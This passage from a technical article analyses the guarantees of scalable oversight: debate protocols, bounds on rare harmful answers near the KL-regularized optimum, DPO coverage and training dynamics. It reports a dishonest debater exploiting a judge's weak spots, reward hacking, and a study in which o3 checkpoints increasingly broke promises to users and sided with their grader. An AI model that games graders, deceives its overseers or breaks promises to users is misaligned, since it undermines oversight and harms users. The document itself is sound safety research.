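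Li and colleagues' example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Those lies are among the two thirds that she says are supportive, so if Bob picks one of these at random, he finds a lie with probability at least

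$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If Alice says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the matter, and Bob might have to check all 50. The table shows how the chance of finding a lie depends on her margin.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
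| 99 | 50 | at least 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | at least 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | at least 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | at least 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity ρ, a measure from the theory of query complexity. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$, such that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to reverse the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17. Bob then picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers are a set of errors that reverses it, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Sensitivity in this sense is exactly the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

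Bob follows a lie through all $d$ rounds with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ (Theorem 4.2). With $\rho$ limited to 4 and three rounds, this probability is at least 1 in 64, and running the debate 293 times catches a lying Alice at least 99% of the time. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument ends in 970,299 small questions.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest Alice wins against any Bob, because all her answers are right and her argument passes the sensitivity check. Bob's random choice works against any Alice, because it depends only on the structure of the argument she has given. He doesn't need to know her strategy or which papers are flawed, so neither debater has to commit to a strategy first. The result also holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate allows Alice to be wrong on a small share of questions.

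An honest Alice wins only if she can find an argument for the correct answer that is not too sensitive and knows the answers to its subclaims. Honesty is also a dominant strategy only if the debate is repeated. In a single run with the numbers above, a lying Alice could have up to a 63 in 64 chance of winning, and if Bob happened to know which paper was flawed, he would do better to pick it than to choose at random.

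### What the lower bound rules out

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that Bob and the judge cooperate honestly, see the whole tree of subclaims in advance and can question Alice as much as they like. Even then, if every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the small questions at the end are all different, they need at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ human judgements to be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. For the claim with 50 supporting papers out of 99, being right 90% of the time takes at least 40 judgements. The count measures the total work of checking, including judgements that Bob predicts himself, so a developer might need to ask real people much less often.

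Therefore, no new set of rules can make a sensitive argument work as long as human judgement is a black box, which can be questioned but not inspected. Alice might still find a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion. A protocol might also exploit limits on her computing power, since the bound allows her any strategy. The classical proof that a single prover can convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE depends on looking inside the box, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement.

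Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar kind of stability to do without Bob. They object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. In their protocols, a single prover convinces a verifier of the result of a computation that consults people, if that result stays the same when a small fraction of the people's answers change. The verifier can then spot-check a few answers. Without a condition like this, spot-checking can't work in general, because the result might depend on every answer. Their method needs an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice break up each claim as the debate proceeds.

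### When the judge is wrong

All of these protocols define the right answer to a small question as the one the human judge gives. The theorems therefore show that the winning answer is the one the judge would reach by answering every small question in the argument, but they do not show that this answer is true. The 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes this explicit by writing $H$ for the human and $M$ for the full computation, and stating as a separate assumption that $M(H)$ is safe.

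Stability gives some protection against the judge's errors. Suppose that 66 of 99 papers really support a claim, that the judge assesses each paper directly, and that the limit on ρ is 6. If the judge wrongly rejects up to seven of the 66, Alice still wins by arguing for the true conclusion. With 8 to 25 such errors, neither conclusion passes the sensitivity check, so Alice loses whatever she says. With 26 or more, she wins by arguing for the false conclusion.

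A judge could easily make seven scattered mistakes, and asking several judges would remove many of them. Twenty-six mistakes in the same direction would require a shared cause, such as a prejudice against a statistical method that many of the papers use, and adding judges with the same prejudice wouldn't help. The rule for combining the subclaims can also be wrong. If most of the papers analysed the same flawed dataset, a majority of them proves little even if the judge reads each one correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may not work because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

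An early experiment in *AI safety via debate* shows what skilled debaters do with an imperfect judge. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed three pixels, using a search through 10,000 possible continuations per move. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, so debate helped this judge a great deal. But the judge's ordinary errors were spread over many digits, while the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. The dishonest player had found the judge's particular weaknesses. (The rules probably contributed, because players could reveal only non-zero pixels, and the honest one couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have a line.)

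The main risk the paper identifies with human judges is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. The paper suggests giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, changing their instructions and identifying the questions that people can't judge reliably. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate lists judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem, and the 2025 post offers only a partial remedy.

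Experiments with people have had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to help people check the output of AI models. They found that the people probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more encouraging about human judges than about the models that might replace them. Developers have a reason to replace human judges because human time is expensive, and the original debate proposal was to train a model to predict the judge's verdicts. A developer who did this would have to check that the model changes its verdict when a person would.

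## How much of the guarantee survives just short of the optimum?

A policy with a small optimality gap is close to the exact optimum on average, but it can still give rare harmful answers much more often than the optimum does. If the optimum gives a harmful answer once in a million times, a policy that scores 0.05 lower can give one about 5% of the time at β = 0.1. DPO and debate have guarantees of the same kind, but DPO's weakens when the reference policy rarely gives some possible answers, and debate's weakens as debates get deeper.

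### From a gap to a distance

The proof that the reward-tilted policy $\pi^*$ is optimal also gave the exact amount by which any other policy falls short. Averaged over training prompts, it is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

If a policy's score is $\varepsilon$ below the optimum, its divergence from the optimal policy is $\varepsilon/\beta$, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls a standard fact. A gap of 0.05 therefore means a divergence of 0.5 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.1 nats at β = 0.5. The gap is measured from the best of all possible policies, so a network that has reached the best score its architecture allows can still have a large gap.

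*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) expresses the gap as β times the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over what the policy itself does. If each token is a step, small errors add up over a long answer. A policy that stays within 0.01 nats of the optimum at every token can be 10 nats away over 1,000 tokens, which is a gap of 1 at β = 0.1. Errors after openings that the policy almost never writes add almost nothing to the sum, as in the earlier prefilling example.

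### A bound on any bad event

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's answer is harmful, and $q$ the same probability for the optimum. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove an identity for distributions that consist of two separate parts. Splitting the answers into harmful ones and all others gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathrm{kl}(p, q) + p\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{harm}} \,\|\, \pi^*_{\text{harm}}) + (1-p)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{other}} \,\|\, \pi^*_{\text{other}}),$$

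where $\pi_{\text{harm}}$ is the distribution of the policy's harmful answers, $\pi_{\text{other}}$ is that of its other answers, and

$$\mathrm{kl}(p, q) = p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The last two terms of the identity are never negative, so $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) \le \varepsilon/\beta$. A simpler bound follows because $-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is at most ln 2:

$$p \ln \frac{1}{q} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta} + \ln 2.$$

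The bound works for any event, harmful or not. It also works for graded harm. If each answer has a harm score between 0 and 1, $p$ and $q$ can be the average scores. This follows from an inequality that is central to the proofs in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017).

When β = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and $q$ is one in a million, the simple bound gives $p \le$ 8.6%, and solving $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = 0.5$ exactly lowers the limit to 5.1%. The table shows the exact limit on $p$ for other values.

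| Harmful answers at the optimum | ε/β = 0.5 | ε/β = 0.1 | ε/β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 3.7% | 0.82% |
| 1 in a million | 5.1% | 1.2% | 0.16% |
| 1 in a billion | 3.1% | 0.68% | 0.08% |

Reducing $q$, the optimum's rate of harmful answers, from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the limit by less than half, because the limit depends on $q$ mainly through its logarithm. Guaranteeing at most ten harmful answers in a million when the optimum gives one requires ε/β to be below about 0.000014. At β = 0.1, the gap ε must be below about 1.4 millionths of a unit of reward.

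### Why the bound can't be improved

Some policy always reaches the limit. One example is the optimum with the total probability of harmful answers raised from $q$ to $p$ and the proportions within each group unchanged. The last two terms of the identity are then zero, so the gap is exactly $\beta\, \mathrm{kl}(p,q)$.

In the earlier three-answer example with the correct reward and β = 0.5, the optimum gives the harmful answer 0.025% of the time. A policy built this way with a gap of 0.05 gives it 2.7% of the time. The reference policy gives it 1% of the time but scores lower, at 0.785 compared with 0.802. A policy can therefore score higher than the reference policy and also be more harmful, even when the reward is correct.

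Lowering β hardly helps if the gap stays the same. At β = 0.1 the optimum gives the harmful answer about 3 times in 100 billion, some 7 million times less often than at β = 0.5. But a gap of 0.05 then corresponds to 0.5 nats instead of 0.1, so a policy with that gap can still give the harmful answer up to 2.6% of the time.

Training may well never produce such a policy, but ruling it out takes evidence other than the size of the gap, such as direct tests for harmful answers.

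A finite gap from the optimum gives complete protection only against answers that the reference policy never gives. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that any chance of such an answer makes the objective minus infinity. Cohen and colleagues prefer a KL penalty to one based on total variation distance for this reason. As with the exact optimum, this protection matters for a language model only if the developer has blocked some outputs.

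Rare good behaviour has even less protection. Suppose the optimum asks a person for help in 5% of cases. A policy that never asks, but is otherwise the same, has a divergence from the optimum of −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats. At β = 0.1, the gap is only 0.005, about a tenth of the gap from making a one-in-a-million answer appear 5% of the time.

### An average over training prompts

The bound on $p$ applies to the overall rate across training prompts, so the harmful answers can be concentrated on a few of them. If a policy always gives an answer that the optimum gives once in a million times, its KL divergence from the optimum on that prompt is 13.8 nats. If the average divergence can be as high as 0.5 nats, a policy could match the optimum on 96.4% of prompts and give such a harmful answer every time on the other 3.6%.

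Rarer prompts affect the average even less. If one training prompt in 1,000 asks for help with a particular kind of attack, a policy that always complied with those requests but was otherwise optimal would have a gap of about 0.0014 at β = 0.1.

The guarantee carries over to deployment if the mix of prompts changes by a limited amount. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in training, the gap grows at most tenfold. But a gap of 0.05 could then become 0.5, which at β = 0.1 raises the limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million answer from 5.1% to 41%. If deployment includes prompts that training never did, the gap has no such bound.

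### Measuring the gap

A developer can estimate the policy's score by sampling its answers and averaging the reward minus the KL penalty. The best possible score, $\beta \ln Z$, is harder to estimate. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write $Z$ as an average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference policy's answers. When $\beta$ is small, a few rare answers with high rewards can make up most of that average.

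Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of 1 once in 10,000 answers and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, $Z$ is $1 + 0.0001 \times (e^{10} - 1)$, or 3.2, and the best score is 0.116. A developer who samples 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of seeing no rewarded answer, and would then estimate $Z$ as 1 and the best score as 0, so the reference policy would look optimal. Averaging many such estimates doesn't remove the error, because the logarithm of a sample mean is, on average, below the logarithm of the true mean. The estimated gap therefore tends to be too small, which is dangerous because a policy can look closer to the optimum than it is.

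A known maximum reward gives a safe alternative because the best score can't exceed it. The gap is therefore at most the maximum reward minus the policy's score. This bound can be very loose. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the exact optimum scores 0.852 and the maximum reward is 1, so a developer whose policy had reached the optimum could conclude only that the gap is below 0.148. A gap of that size would allow a harmful rate of 6.4%, while the true rate is 0.025%.

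Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, describe a test of optimality that doesn't need $Z$. At the optimum,

$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

has the same value for every answer to a prompt. Its variance is therefore zero at the optimum, and Tang and colleagues prove that no other policy with the same support has zero variance. But a small variance doesn't imply a small gap. In the example with one rewarded answer in 10,000, the reference policy's standard deviation is only 0.01, although its gap is 0.116. And a sample of 1,000 answers would probably show no variation at all, so the test misses the same rare answers that the estimate of $Z$ does.

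### DPO and coverage

A policy can minimise the DPO loss exactly and still have a large gap on $J$. In the earlier example where nobody rated the harmful answer, the policy that gives that answer 90% of the time has a gap of 3.6. A guarantee for DPO therefore needs some condition on the data.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gap for DPO. A DPO policy implies a reward, $\hat r(y) = \beta \ln (\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant. Let $s$ be the root-mean-square error of this reward on the reference policy's answers, and suppose no policy under consideration gives any answer more than $C$ times as often as the reference policy does. Then the gap is at most a constant times $C s$ (Theorem 4.1).

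The proof starts from the fact that the DPO policy is the exact optimum for its own implied reward, so it scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on that reward. Any shortfall on the true reward must come from errors in $\hat r$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r - \hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \hat r].$$

The mean squared error under either policy is at most $C$ times its value under the reference policy. Each average is therefore at most $\sqrt{C}\, s$ in size, and the gap is at most $2\sqrt{C}\, s$. (Song and colleagues apply the same step to pairs of answers, which produces the factor $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$ and a looser bound whenever $C$ is above 2.)

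In the three-answer example, $C$ is 100 because the reference policy gives the harmful answer 1% of the time. Keeping the gap below 0.05 then requires an error $s$ of at most 0.0025. $C$ is far larger for real text. If some 100-token answer has a probability of one half at each token, $C$ is at least $2^{100}$, and its square root is at least about $10^{15}$.

When coverage is good, a developer can get a much tighter bound than the rare-event bound. With $s$ = 0.0025, a gap of 0.05 would allow the harmful answer 2.7% of the time at β = 0.5. But that answer makes up 1% of the reference policy's output, so the implied reward can be wrong about it by at most 0.0025/√0.01, or 0.025. That error raises the answer's probability by at most about 11%, from 0.025% to 0.027%. This works only for answers common enough that a mistake about them would noticeably raise the average error.

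If coverage fails completely, DPO has no guarantee. In Song and colleagues' Proposition 4.1, the reference policy gives only two of the three possible answers. Suppose the implied reward is too low by 0.01 on both of them. At β = 0.1, their total probability falls to $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. The KL penalty for that answer is infinite, so $J$ is minus infinity even though the implied reward is off by only 0.01 on every answer in the data.

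RLHF needs less coverage. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF optimum has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy, and only policies within that distance need good coverage (Theorem 4.2). Song and colleagues caution that a bounded KL divergence still allows very large ratios between the two policies' probabilities. Even for the exact RLHF optimum, the upper bound on this ratio is 485 million when $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

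They therefore add a KL penalty to DPO and calculate it on new answers sampled from the policy, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the divergence from the reference policy from 44.9 to 27.1 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 46%. The penalty limits this divergence but doesn't show how far the policy is from the optimum.

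Other methods aim to require coverage of only the best policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) measures coverage by averaging the ratio of a policy's probability to the data's over the policy's own answers. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, with data from the reference policy, this average is 1.18 for $\pi^*$ and 100 for a policy that always gives the harmful answer. DPO's guarantee depends on the 100, while the guarantee for the paper's modified method depends on the 1.18. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gets a similar result by adding a chi-squared term to the penalty. Like the Rényi divergence of order 2, this term heavily penalizes large probability ratios.

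Fresh comparisons also speed up convergence. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that when a method uses only comparisons of the starting model's answers, its worst-case error falls no faster than the square root of $C'/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C'$ is a related measure of coverage. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes 100 times as many comparisons. If DPO collects a large enough batch of comparisons from its current policy in each round, the same improvement takes only twice as many. The proof assumes a simple class of policies that contains $\pi^*$, and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model.

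### Approximate equilibria in debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice argues for an answer and Bob estimates the probabilities of her subclaims. The corresponding quantity is the distance α from a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a pair of strategies an α-approximate equilibrium if neither player could gain more than α by changing strategy, given that Alice leads and Bob responds.

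Let ρ be the stability of Alice's arguments and $d$ the number of levels in the debate. An honest Alice with a suitable argument earns at least $R = 1/\rho^{d+1}$. Suppose that at an approximate equilibrium she answers a share γ of questions wrongly. Some Bob could hold her average payoff to $(1-\gamma)R + \eta$, where η allows for small errors in his estimates. The actual Bob does at most α worse than that, so

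$$V \;\le\; (1-\gamma)R + \eta + \alpha,$$

where $V$ is Alice's average payoff. If she switched to honesty, she would earn at least $R - 2\delta R$, provided that at most a share $\delta R$ of questions lacks an argument she fully knows, and at most the same share lacks a stable one. She can't gain more than α by switching, so

$$V \;\ge\; R - 2\delta R - \alpha.$$

Combining the two inequalities gives

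$$\gamma \;\le\; 2\delta + \frac{\eta + 2\alpha}{R} \;=\; 2\delta + \rho^{d+1}(\eta + 2\alpha).$$

If η equals $\delta R$ and α is below it, fewer than 5δ of Alice's answers are wrong, as Theorem 6.2 states. (The proof assumes that payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Summed over several rounds, Alice's losses could slightly exceed 1, which at ρ = 4 would raise the term 2δ to at most about 2.7δ.)

The factor $\rho^{d+1}$ makes the bound very sensitive to depth. The table shows how small α must be to keep wrong answers below 5%, which means setting δ to 0.01.

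| Levels | Honest reward, ρ = 4 | Limit on α, ρ = 4 | Limit on α, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.00063 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 0.000039 | 0.00063 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | 0.0000024 | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 0.00000024 | 0.0000000024 | 0.0000049 |

Each extra level divides the limit by ρ. The last round of a debate can be worth up to 1, but honesty earns very little on average, so an imperfection that is tiny compared with the stakes can exceed the entire reward for honesty. With three levels and ρ = 4, an α of 0.001 raises the bound on wrong answers to 54%. With a more sensitive argument, where ρ = 100, three levels would require an α below one in 10 billion.

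Depth also makes the theorem's other conditions stricter. At ρ = 4 and δ = 0.01, the share of questions without a stable argument can be at most 1 in 25,600 for three levels and 1 in 409,600 for five. The proof's bound on Bob's size grows with $1/\eta^2$, so each extra level multiplies the bound by at least 16.

Debate does have one advantage over the KL-penalised objective, which is that the value of honest play is known in advance and nobody has to estimate $Z$. Rearranging the first inequality gives

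$$\gamma \;\le\; 1 - \rho^{d+1}(V - \eta - \alpha),$$

so if Bob is close to his best response, a developer can work out a bound from Alice's average payoff. Suppose that at three levels and ρ = 4 she earns 0.0038 on average, just below the honest reward of 0.0039. If η and α are both 0.000039, at most 4.7% of her answers are wrong. This is an average over the questions used in training, so the errors could still be concentrated on one rare type of question.

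If individual payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring the average payoff with a standard error equal to the table's limit on α would take about 6.6 million debates at three levels and 1.7 billion at five. The developer would also have to show that no better Bob exists. Training new Bobs against a frozen Alice can show that the current Bob is too weak, but failing to find a better one doesn't prove that none exists.

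## Does training get near the optimum in practice?

Training does not reliably get near the exact optimum. It can stall because it never samples the answers that the optimum favours, and two runs with the same exact optimum can produce policies of very different quality. The optimum still predicts some results, including part of the loss of variety in models' answers after reinforcement learning.

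### Answers that training never finds

Suppose the reference policy gives the only good answer to a prompt once in a billion times. That answer earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. At β = 0.04, tilting multiplies its odds by $e^{25}$, or 72 billion, so the optimal policy gives it 98.6% of the time. But a developer who samples a million answers from the reference policy has a 99.9% chance of never seeing it. All the sampled answers then earn 0, so training doesn't favour any of them, and the policy stays at the reference with an optimality gap of 0.17.

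Even with exact gradients, progress would be extremely slow. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be its advantage, here its reward minus the policy's average reward. Gradient ascent on expected reward then changes the odds between two answers at the rate

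$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Training multiplies each answer's advantage by the answer's probability, so the probability of a rare answer hardly changes, however good the answer is. If we treat all the other answers as one, a good answer takes about 9 million times as long to reach a probability of 50% when it starts at one in a billion as when it starts at 1%.

A stall like this can also prevent harm. If the rare answer is harmful and the reward model overrates it, the trained policy isn't dangerous even though the exact optimum is. That protection could disappear if the developer sampled more answers, even if the objective stayed the same.

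### Rewards that barely vary

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero whenever the rewards for the policy's answers have a small standard deviation, whether the answers are all good or all bad. The rare answer is an extreme case of this problem. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of a whole batch, but prompts with little variation in reward still contribute almost nothing to it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward but can't help when all the sampled answers earn the same reward.

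Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a bound on training time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be arbitrarily slow to learn from, because a correct ranking doesn't require well-separated scores. (The proof of this second result assumes a separate score for each answer, and both results assume exact gradients.)

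A policy with low reward variance can still be close to the optimum. If all the rewards lie within a range much smaller than β, the gap is about the variance divided by 2β. For example, if half the answers get a reward of 0.49 and half get 0.51, the gap at β = 0.1 is 0.0005. The gap is large only if rare answers have much higher rewards or β is very small.

Razin and colleagues tested the effect on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model to stand in for the true reward. They compared five learned reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, with one that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward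 itself. With longer training on learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A reward model that works well for a short training run may therefore have a worse optimum.

### Lost diversity

Language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the exact optimum often has this reduced variety too, because it multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(reward difference/β). At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward of two initially equally likely answers $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the KL penalty as a safeguard against collapse because every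 answer keeps some probability at the optimum, but at odds like these that probability is too small to matter in practice.

If two responses have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference policy's odds between them, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference policy gives one correct proof 10% of the time, a second 0.1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise, and both proofs earn the same reward. When β is small, the optimum gives the first proof about 99% of the time and the second about 1%.

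The tilting formula predicted the trained policy's behaviour well in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 1 and the other 0.75, but the second was 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy. By the formula, the optimum should switch from favouring the second answer to the first when β falls below 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

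A test on a language model fits the exact optimum less well. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The exact optimum would have kept the starting odds, so it can't explain the runs that ended with only 2. It would explain the runs that ended with only 1 if the starting model almost never wrote 2.

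Sinha and colleagues' equation suggests that training was also favoring correct answers that were already more probable. Suppose a policy gives correct answers A and B 60% and 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. A and B have the same advantage, but A gets a larger update because it is more probable. Under the equation, the odds of A over B rise from 2:1 to about 4:1 by the time wrong answers fall to 1%, and to about 10:1 by the time they fall to 0.1%. With finite samples, chance could give B the lead instead.

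*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that training on correctness alone, without a KL penalty, leaves open how the model splits probability between the correct answers A and B. The training path therefore determines the split. With a penalty, exact gradients would eventually restore the reference model's odds between A and B, but if the penalty is weak, this might take longer than the training run.

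GX-Chen and colleagues also changed the optimum to test whether training would then produce more diverse answers. Their method raises the rewards of good answers that are rare under the reference policy just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. In the example with two proofs, the second would earn an extra 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, at β = 0.1. On the integer task, many runs then gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. This is good evidence that the optimum influences what training produces, even where it doesn't determine the result. The effect was weaker in a chat experiment, where the method improved two measures of diversity but the trained model's answers still varied less in meaning than the starting model's.

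### Same optimum, different results

A more direct test is to compare two training methods that have the same exact optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. As with iterative GRPO, if every round reached its optimum, $k$ rounds at β would give the same policy as a single run at β/k.

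They trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model to provide the true reward. One run used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.06 without resets. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. (Five rounds at 0.3 correspond to 0.06, and 1,200 steps make six rounds, so the match is approximate. But no fixed β that they tried did as well as resets.)

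The table shows how often the true reward favoured the model's summary over a reference summary.

| | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

If both methods had reached the same exact optimum, they would have produced the same policy and the same true reward. At least one of them was therefore some distance from the optimum, and we couldn't tell from the proxy reward. Likelihood displacement in DPO also showed that the training path matters, but the data in that case often allowed many solutions, while the solution here is unique.

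Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter maxima, where small changes to the network's weights lower the policy's reward less. They argue that exploiting a reward model's errors often leads to sharp maxima, and that long rounds of training between resets lead to flatter ones. During each round, the gradient spiked and then shrank. As it shrank, the sharpness and the reward model's error on the policy's answers also fell.

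They also tested the simpler explanation that resets help only by gradually weakening the penalty. Lowering β to β/i in round $i$ while keeping the original reference gives the same optimum in each round as resetting the reference. This did better than a fixed β but worse than resets.

The evidence for flatness is suggestive but not conclusive. The proof covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not text, and the paper acknowledges that a reward model could also have flat maxima in the wrong places. Resets were less successful on a second task, following general instructions, where they lost to an ordinary KL penalty at two of three model sizes. Penalising large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, beat both methods at every size. For the largest model, it won 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% for the KL penalty and 49.2% for resets.

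### Training debaters

The guarantees for debate hold only if training finds an approximate equilibrium, which is harder to test than convergence to a single optimum. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play a version of prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. With the larger models, the estimator's scores still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50%.

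Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, and that good incentives at equilibrium don't make the equilibrium learnable. Their experiment is too small to support this. Training lasted about 100 iterations and updated the prover every fifth one, or about 20 times. A flat KL divergence after so few updates shows that the prover had barely started to learn, not that it couldn't reach an equilibrium. Guan and Hou themselves list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power as likely causes, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

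The game also differed from the one in the theorem. The estimator learned to match the judge's labels instead of minimising the prover's payoff, and nothing ensured that the prover's arguments were stable. The experiment does show that models of this size need help to start learning. Guan and Hou recommend checking the judge's reliability and training the estimator separately before the two models learn together. Even if the game matched the theorem, learning could be slow, because the reward for honest play in deep debates is so small that noise could easily hide it.

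Other experiments have had more success. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue for opposite answers to questions about long texts. A language-model judge was more accurate when the debaters had trained to win. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate. Kim and Lee's 2026 experiment with prover-verifier games used models of similar size to Guan and Hou's, and training changed the players' behaviour substantially, though the task was school mathematics with known answers. Competitive training can therefore work, but neither experiment measured how far the trained models were from an equilibrium.

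### Does more training make a model follow its grader?

Wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a policy that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does whatever earns a high score. Both can be exact optima on the training data, so reaching the optimum doesn't determine which one the developers get. Where the grader makes mistakes, the second policy scores higher.

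*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* looked for this difference in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers instilled the opposing beliefs described earlier by fine-tuning two copies of each version on invented documents. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise.

The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed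 little during training. This suggests that training did not simply make the models more responsive to any belief.

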